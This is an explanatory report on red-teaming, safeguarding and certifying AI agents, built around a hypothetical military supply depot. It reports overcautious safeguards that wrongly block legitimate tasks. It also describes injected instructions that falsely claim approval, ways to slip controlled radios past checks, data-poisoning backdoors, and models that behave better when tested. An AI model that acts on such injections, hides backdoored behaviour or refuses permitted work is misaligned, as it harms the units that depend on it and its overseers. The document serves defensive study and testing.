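Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract rules from a written policy, then used ordinary software to find faulty rules and enforce the rest. They tested the result on τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark that CRAFT used. Their agent ran on the kind of small model that an isolated depot could host. They also used AgentDojo, a benchmark with malicious instructions planted in what an agent reads, as did Palumbo and colleagues.

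PolicyGuide, a system built by Kang and colleagues, turns the policy into a flowchart. Before the agent answers each message, a second model identifies which step each request has reached and gives the agent its next instruction. At the depot, that instruction might be to get a reviewer's approval before preparing a controlled drug for release. A check on the release alone would detect a missing approval only at the end.

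| Safeguard and test | Violations or successful attacks, without and with it | Legitimate work completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of changes | 39.2% → 47.6% of tasks |
| NOMOS, retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of changes | 52.4% → 50.2% of tasks |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0% of attacks | 79.2% → 70.8% of tasks |
| FORGE, looser policy | 14.1% → 0.9% of attacks | 83.7% → 62.5% of tasks |
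| FORGE, stricter policy | 14.1% → 0.6% of attacks | 83.7% → 33.2% of tasks |
| PolicyGuide, airline | 20.0% → 8.7% of CRAFT attacks | 43.3% → 58.7% of permitted changes |

The agents, models and tasks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the three systems. They do show that a fix can sometimes improve safety without reducing task success. Most of the airline violations in the first row were changes that the agent made without the customer's confirmation. A forbidden change often spoiled the task anyway, so blocking it gave the agent another chance to get the task right. If one confirmation could cover several announced changes, the starting rate would be 36.8% instead of 66.3%, and the drop from there would still be large.

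In other tests, the fixes sharply reduced the legitimate work agents completed. FORGE's stricter policy blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted material. Its looser policy evaluated each action separately and almost doubled the work completed, with nearly the same protection. In a set of messaging tasks, Yu and colleagues corrected one rule and cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The drop was largest where the agent had to act on names or addresses it found by reading. A depot agent regularly acts on details it reads in delivery notes and compatibility tables, so the depot should prefer rules about the item, quantity and approval to rules about what the agent has read.

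A single bad rule can block many valid actions, even in a set of rules that helps overall. Reddy and colleagues added four checks, which raised a small model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% and GPT-5.2's from 61.2% to 71.6%. Almost all of the small model's gain came from a check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. But a check on baggage was wrong 40 of the 42 times it blocked one.

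If new checks wrongly refused only 3% of the depot's 300 requests an hour, referrals would rise from 30 to 39 an hour, and the average wait for a reviewer from 3 minutes to 57. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* also warns that developers switch the protection off entirely when its rules are too narrow.

PolicyGuide's main benefit is reliability. The share of tasks that the agent got right in all four runs rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks. Telecom, where the order of steps matters most, accounted for most of the gain, rising from 19% to 61%. The retail gain was small enough to be chance. Giving the agent the flowchart without the second model to track its progress didn't make it more reliable at permitted changes. PolicyGuide also did much better on permitted changes than ToolGuard, a set of fixed code checks, which cut the share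 completed from 43.3% to 21.2%.

The guidance costs $0.34 to $0.56 per task and makes each task take about five and a half times as long. At the depot, that would leave more time for the stock to change while the agent works. PolicyGuide is also only advisory. If the agent retries an action immediately after the first refusal, the action goes through, and an error in the guiding model doesn't stop the agent either. A depot could use PolicyGuide to help the agent follow procedures, but would still need a hard check on controlled items.

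### When the policy is the problem

Some findings show that the agent followed a bad rule. In the convoy example, the five-day reserve blocked a release that would have served the mission. Besaw (2026), a chief warrant officer who works on supply policy, makes a similar complaint about US Army rules in *From Regulation to Reality*. Besaw argues that regulations from the Cold War make commanders choose between following the rules and completing the mission. Besaw wants rules that state what commanders must achieve and leave the method to them.

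The Army's revisions so far are more modest than the argument. It has cut paperwork for tracking property, simplified how it handles minor losses that involve no negligence, and moved supply records onto handheld devices. Besaw reports that inspectors still sometimes ask for paper copies. None of the listed revisions covers what an AI agent may do.

An outcome-based rule such as "Keep the brigade's trucks running" gives a commander room for judgment, but it would be awkward for an agent because a rule checker can't test a release against it. One solution is to give people broad aims and the agent exact limits, which a named commander can change quickly. Besaw describes how Army teams now revise policy by working with the soldiers who use the rules to find where they no longer fit. This approach would suit a depot too, since supply clerks probably know better than anyone where the rules no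 longer fit.

### The "risk continuum"

The Army is also considering whether its agents' limits should depend on the situation. The idea came out of a wargame at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, executives from 14 technology companies discussed an imagined Pacific crisis in 2027, in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks and adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said his staff needed to work out a continuum of acceptable risk.

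This proposal was about defending networks, and no finished version seems to be public. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that by October a governance board was deciding which tasks an agent could do unsupervised. But AFCEA, a military communications association, quotes Eubank as saying that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf".

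### Should the rules loosen in wartime?

Besaw argues that the rules should be loosened because strict ones cause dangerous delays when fighting is fast. At the depot, for example, the convoy that needs 25 pumps might wait an hour for an overworked reviewer. According to MeriTalk, Pugh argues for loosening the rules because hostile users will adopt AI whatever rules the United States sets, so U.S. forces can't hold back out of fear.

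The argument against looser rules in wartime is that an agent's judgment is least reliable then. Stock counts are old, enemies are trying to corrupt the records, and reviewers have the least time to catch mistakes. An enemy might also fake an emergency to trigger the looser rules. *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, a Tom's Hardware article about planned cyber weapons, quotes William Marcellino, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that the military trusts 19-year-old corporals with live ammunition partly because they know enough about the world to realise when they shouldn't do something, and that current public AI lacks this knowledge.

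Besaw and Marcellino don't really contradict each other, because Besaw wants more discretion for commanders, who needn't pass it on to an agent. Speed is also a weaker reason to loosen an agent's limits for supplies than for networks, because a truck's journey often leaves time to ask someone. Loosening a limit is easiest to justify when the depot can repair the harm from a breach. A higher value limit for tyres would free reviewers during a surge, and the depot could recover some of the tyres if the agent made a mistake. Letting the agent release encrypted radios by itself would be much harder to justify.

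### Writing down what the agent may do

If limits are going to change in a crisis, someone should write the changes down beforehand. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose a document for this called an Agentic Delegation Policy. It sorts actions into three tiers: those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, whatever anyone tells it. Here is a version for the depot, with an invented wartime setting:

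| Tier | Normal setting | Wartime setting |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Release uncontrolled stock worth up to $50,000, keeping five days' supply | Release uncontrolled stock worth up to $150,000, keeping three days' supply |
| Advisory | Propose releasing a controlled item or drawing on the reserve | The same, with an extra duty officer to answer |
| Prohibited | Change its own limits, edit its log, or switch to the wartime setting | The same, including extending the wartime setting |

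A named commander would turn on the wartime setting, which would expire after a fixed time unless the commander renewed it. The red team would need to test both settings, since good results under the normal limits are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it can release three times as much.

The proposed policy also covers when the agent must stop trying, which sources it may trust, what it may remember and when it must ask a person. Arora and colleagues point out that omitting a stopping rule is also a decision, and a common cause of runaway behaviour. They also want teams to record, before building anything, why simpler software wouldn't do. For a hospital agent, they suggest a target of cutting discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A depot that set a similar target might find that a scripted bot could handle routine reorders.

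Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and worked through two examples, but haven't tested whether such documents prevent failures. A written limit also doesn't show how an agent behaves within it. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's authority from how independently it acts, and propose a score for that independence. They tried the score in a simulation of the beer game, an exercise in which firms along a supply chain order from each other. More autonomy helped firms nearer the source of supply and harmed those nearer the customer, though its overall link with cost was weak. One level of autonomy may therefore not suit every depot, and owners should track how many releases each agent makes without human involvement.

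### Old tests and fresh attacks

The team should keep the test that exposed the radio fault as a regression test and run it after every change, including a change of model. If a fault appears in one run in ten, the team needs about 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it again.

Regression tests should include ordinary requests, because a fix can block them. When Reddy and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, their checks made the agent do worse on three tasks. In a study by Yu and colleagues, a policy told an agent to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment, but their software turned this into a ban on asking for payment while a bill was overdue. They found the error by replaying old conversations through the new rule, which refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. A depot could replay last month's requests before its new checks go live. But a replay can't show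 what the agent would do after a refusal. In one airline task, the same check repeatedly blocked an agent, which never found a permitted solution.

Two sensible rules can also block each other. If the depot reserves a radio only after a reviewer approves it, but the reviewer can approve only a radio that is already reserved, no radio will ever leave the depot. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their software would not detect this conflict because it checks each rule separately.

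It also helps to judge a fix by something other than the rule it added. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate, handwritten set of rules, then audited that set and found two retail rules missing. Adding them to the set raised the measured rate of remaining violations from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the new safeguard had never covered those cases.

Regression tests show only that the old attack no longer works, so the red team also needs new attacks from people who know about the fix. Yu and colleagues tested their rules for a banking agent by planting instructions with false claims that the rules' conditions had been met, for example that the customer had given approval. No money reached the attacker, but in 4.9% of cases the agent paid someone the customer had paid before. They describe this as an internal stress test, and an independent team might have found more.

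A fresh red team can try to get around each depot repair. It could request a vehicle kit that contains an encrypted radio but is listed under its own uncontrolled stock number. It could repeatedly reserve pumps without collecting them, so that no other unit can have any, or fill the limited queue with requests that all claim top priority. If the kit gets through, the finding stays open. If the owners can't yet check inside every kit, they should record that as a remaining risk. Richard and colleagues recommend giving each such risk an owner and setting a condition that ends the decision to tolerate it. For the kits, the owner might be the officer in charge of controlled stores, and the decision could expire whenever the catalogue or the model changes.

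## How much testing is enough to declare an agent ready?

Even if the depot's owners have repaired the faults that the red team found and every regression test passes, "ready" could still mean that the agent may connect to a military network, that it has passed an operational test, or that units may use it. Different people grant these approvals, and none guarantees the others.

| Approval | Question | Who grants it in the United States | What it leaves open at the depot |
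|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate | Is the system secure enough for a government network? | An authorising official, who accepts the security risk | Whether the agent sends pumps to the right unit |
| Operational test | Does it work for its real users in realistic conditions? | Usually the operational test agency of the service that is buying it | Whether its benefits justify the remaining risk |
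| Fielding decision | May units use it? | In a formal purchasing programme, the milestone decision authority, who approves each stage | How it will behave after its next change |

Executive Gov (2024) reported that Army developers must make sure generative AI applications have authority to operate on the defence network. Getting that authority can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Congress has written two remedies into law, continuous authorisation and reciprocity. Under reciprocity, one service accepts another's approval, but the article describes this as still largely aspirational.

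Richard and colleagues, who draw on British and NATO practice as well as American, also separate testing from the decision to field a system. Testers produce data, and evaluators judge the data against set criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs that judgment alongside operational need, cost and schedule. They write in general terms and don't assign the decision to a particular British or NATO office.

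### Rules written for older kinds of AI

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main American rules for operational tests of AI. Its suggested methods include combinatorial testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a program random or unexpected inputs. Testers must keep some test data that the developers never see, and must check whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

However, the manual, as issued in December 2024, doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover the depot's agent if the agent runs on a language model. According to the manual, an update will follow when procedures for testing these technologies mature. The agent would still need testing, because the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers operational tests of Pentagon systems in general. But the testers would have to work out for themselves how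 to test a language model that releases stock.

In 2025 the Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing, which looks for faults while a system is still under development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) came out in February, and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. The responsible office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* (Department of Defense), describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon added a manual on cyber testing during development.

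The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons, so it wouldn't govern a depot agent. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, the under secretary for research and engineering told senators in May 2026 that the directive needs updating.

Congress may also ask for more evidence of results. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the next defence authorisation bill as they stood in July. Both would make fairly modest reforms, such as encouraging the Pentagon to set measures of success, and the Senate version has many reporting requirements.

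### More pressure and fewer testers

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy built around seven priority projects. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a main purchasing criterion under the strategy is that the newest models can enter service within 30 days of public release. The strategy also calls for a "wartime approach" to removing obstacles, including those in testing and certification. War on the Rocks reports that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements that aren't set by law. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month target and called for standard testing methods, but provided no money for them.

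The Pentagon has cut staff positions at its independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that a May 2025 order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists only 89 posts before the cut, but also shows 30 after it, rising to 45 by January 2026.

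The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled. But by February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify any such case. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has stopped publishing weapons-testing reports, which may make it harder for outsiders to check for such cases in future.

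These cuts might not affect a depot agent directly, since DOT&E mainly oversees weapons and a service's own testers would probably handle logistics software. But DOT&E also issued the manual that leaves out generative AI, and it now has fewer people to write the missing procedures.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is short of staff too. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete.

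The Pentagon is also trying to make testing faster. In March it sought proposals for Mystic Depot, a system that could test new models continuously, including when they act as agents and when they are under attack (Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*). Until such a system exists, the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from vendors, according to War on the Rocks.

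### What clean results prove

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs with no failures | Failure rate is below about | Failures this still allows at 10,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
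| 30 | 9.5% | 950 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days |

The Defense Logistics Agency already issues about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, so the last column is realistic for a large organisation. The figures are upper limits, and the true failure rate could be zero. One failure in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

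If the owners of such a system would tolerate one bad release a month, they would need about 900,000 clean runs to show that the agent met this standard. At a minute each, the runs would take 625 days on one copy of the system, or about a week on 100 copies. Only a rule checker could score that many runs, so the claim could cover only faults that a rule can detect, such as a missing approval.

A low average failure rate can also hide a dangerous type of request. Suppose one request in 1,000 is urgent and can be filled only by substituting an encrypted radio, and the agent always releases the radio without approval. A test of 300 random requests has a 74% chance of including none of these. At 10,000 requests a day, the agent would release about ten encrypted radios a day without approval. The team should therefore set a separate target for each serious harm, such as 300 test runs on this type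 of request with no unapproved release.

### Enemies and repeated runs

The calculation assumes that real requests will resemble the test requests, but an enemy can choose the requests most likely to cause a failure. If the agent fails on one request in 10,000, an enemy who discovers that request can send it every day.

More testing can't rule out every hidden fault. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) discusses backdoors, in which someone corrupts a model's training data so that it misbehaves only when it meets a secret trigger. Testers can't try every possible trigger. The report recommends making such attacks hard to carry out and monitoring the deployed system for drops in performance. Testers can plant a harmless backdoor to check whether the monitoring detects it. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave better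 than they would in real use.

Runs that aren't independent provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose the team reaches 300 runs by repeating ten scenarios 30 times each. If every repeat of a scenario always gives the same result, the team really has ten results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%. For cases in between, survey statisticians use a rough correction:

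effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is only 0.1, the 300 runs give about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3.8%. The team can't estimate ρ from results that contain no failures, so it's safer to use many different scenarios than to repeat a few. Runs also stop being independent if the agent remembers earlier ones.

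### What test evidence can still support

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues ask how much confidence existing test methods can justify in such agents.

Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. They consider the argument the weakest part. At the depot, the claim might be that the agent doesn't release controlled items without approval, and the evidence might be 3,000 clean runs. The argument would have to be a reason to expect the agent to behave in service as it did in those runs. An agent can pass every required test without anyone having a good reason to expect this.

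To reach this conclusion, they screened 26 public documents on testing AI or autonomous systems, mainly from the US, UK and NATO. They extracted 240 practices, such as methods, measures and required procedures, and worked out the assumptions behind each. This gave them eight, all of which hold less well for agents.

| What established testing assumes | How the depot's agent could weaken it |
|---|---|
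| Behaviour falls into groups that a few tests can represent | Two releases of the same value have very different effects on the mission |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which records to read |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | Someone adds a supplier's catalogue after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | An early difference changes every later step |
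| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while its version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent starts to favour clearing the queue over keeping trucks running |
| Parts behave the same together as they did alone | An ordering agent relies on another agent's faulty summary of the stock |
| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Four reviewers face 60 referrals an hour |

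The depot's owners could restore several of these assumptions by using a single agent, fixing its list of tools and clearing its memory every night. Richard and colleagues warn that freezing a system's memory can remove the ability that made it useful, as with a ship-tracking system that remembers ships from one watch to the next. The depot would lose less, because it can keep its stock counts and daily totals in an ordinary database. A narrow logistics agent is therefore probably easier to vouch for than the command systems Richard and colleagues have in mind.

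They then derive ten narrower claims that evidence might support, if the methods mature:

- Three concern what the agent may do. It has a limited role, testers can recognise a bad plan even when the result looks fine, and software checks serious actions before they happen.
- Three concern change over time. The owners can distinguish a real change in behaviour from normal variation, find its cause, and correct it quickly enough everywhere it has spread.
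- Four concern teams of agents. The owners test the whole team as well as its members, observe what the agents send each other, trace failures to their origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in the team.

A team of agents needs its own test, even if each agent has been tested alone. In a 2024 experiment, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone.

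A narrower claim than "the depot's agent is safe" would be that this version breaks the five-day rule in fewer than one in 1,000 releases of uncontrolled items worth up to $50,000, under the listed conditions. An official can challenge each part of that claim and see that it doesn't cover controlled items.

Richard and colleagues did not test any systems. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, so their work can't show how often a passed test misleads anyone. They also interviewed about a dozen experts they found through personal contacts. Classified programmes and informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. Many of the newer methods they discuss come from preprints and have not been validated in command and control. They mostly do not assess the assumption about human supervision.

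### Fielding in stages

Some evidence can come only from real use, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a continuing decision instead of a single event. The owners could give the agent little authority at first and more as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the owners can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Decide on real requests while staff make the actual releases | How often it breaks a rule or disagrees with staff |
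| Small releases | Release uncontrolled items worth up to $5,000 | Whether stock records, deliveries and referrals work together |
| Normal limit | Release uncontrolled items worth up to $50,000 | Whether its performance lasts as units and suppliers get used to it |

At 300 requests an hour, the depot would collect 3,000 cases in ten hours of the shadow stage, though it should spread them over several weeks so that they don't all reflect the same shortage. But if the agent would have released 20 pumps and the staff released none, the real stock record no longer shows what the agent's decisions would have led to. The owners also can't assume that anyone will attack the agent during those weeks, so they still need the red team.

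A lower limit reduces the harm from faults that testing missed. Suppose the agent runs day and night, every request leads to a release, and 0.1% of releases are bad. That makes about seven bad releases a day, which could cost at most about $36,000 with the $5,000 limit or $360,000 with the normal limit. These figures don't include the harm to a unit that goes without the parts.

### When evidence expires

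An agent's owners should decide in advance when its test results will no longer be valid. The Pentagon's AI manual similarly requires programme managers to set criteria for retesting the systems it covers after fielding. It also requires testers to support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

It isn't clear that every military AI project plans for monitoring after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was deployed. Some of the projects were still at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the more than 300 under way.

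At the depot, the evidence might expire after six months, or earlier if:

- the owners change the model, tools, data sources or policy
- the depot loses a reviewer
- the share of requests that the agent refers moves outside its normal range
- the live agent starts to disagree with a frozen copy on the same requests

Richard and colleagues suggest that the owners keep a frozen copy of the agent from when it passed its tests, and regularly give the copy some of the live agent's requests. If the two respond differently, the live agent's memory may be the cause. Richard and colleagues also suggest borrowing from US medical-device regulation, which lets a maker get approval in advance for a limited set of changes. The depot could use this kind of advance approval to add new stock numbers without repeating every test.

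Nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest, and Richard and colleagues list this as a main unresolved question. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline, so they recommend also comparing the agent with a fixed reference. An enemy who learned the threshold could also keep changes in the agent's behaviour just below it.

The owners also need to test the safer mode, because sending every request to a person would overwhelm the four reviewers. Returning to the $5,000 limit or the previous version might do less damage, unless the previous version has the same fault.

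The Pentagon's 30-day target would make new models a frequent reason to retest. Repeating 3,000 automated runs at a minute each takes 50 hours, which fits easily into a month. But four logisticians would need about three weeks to read all the logs, leaving little time for repairs or a fresh red team.

### Should an armed force wait?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That means accepting less certainty about new equipment so that troops don't have to fight without it. This can make sense for a logistics agent. Suppose staff make the wrong decision in 2% of cases, and tests have put the agent's error rate below 1%. If the test cases represent the real work and the mistakes are equally serious, then at 10,000 decisions a day, each day of delay means more than 100 extra wrong decisions.

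An agent's mistakes and the staff's may not be equally serious. Staff at different depots tend to make different mistakes, while copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at the same time, and an enemy may be able to cause it deliberately. Comparing the agent with staff also requires knowing how well the staff do. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the Maven system correctly identified objects 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to War on the Rocks. Those figures date from 2024, and there are no newer public ones to show whether the gap has closed.

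War on the Rocks also argues that skipping tests can slow adoption. If nobody knows where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and stop using it. The article warns that a fluent recommendation can also persuade people to trust a system too much. Operators need test results to know when to rely on a system.

The case for delaying deployment is strongest when more testing could still change the decision. If another week of tests could reveal that the agent releases encrypted radios without approval, the owners should usually run those tests before giving it access to radios. If the only open question is whether it sometimes sends too many tyres, they could let it start handling tyres while they keep testing.

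In an emergency, an official might reasonably field an agent with known faults. If the depot's staff are three days behind and units are running out of parts, an agent that sometimes refers too many requests may be much better than none. The official should still write down the known faults, so that units can plan around them, and set an end date for the approval.
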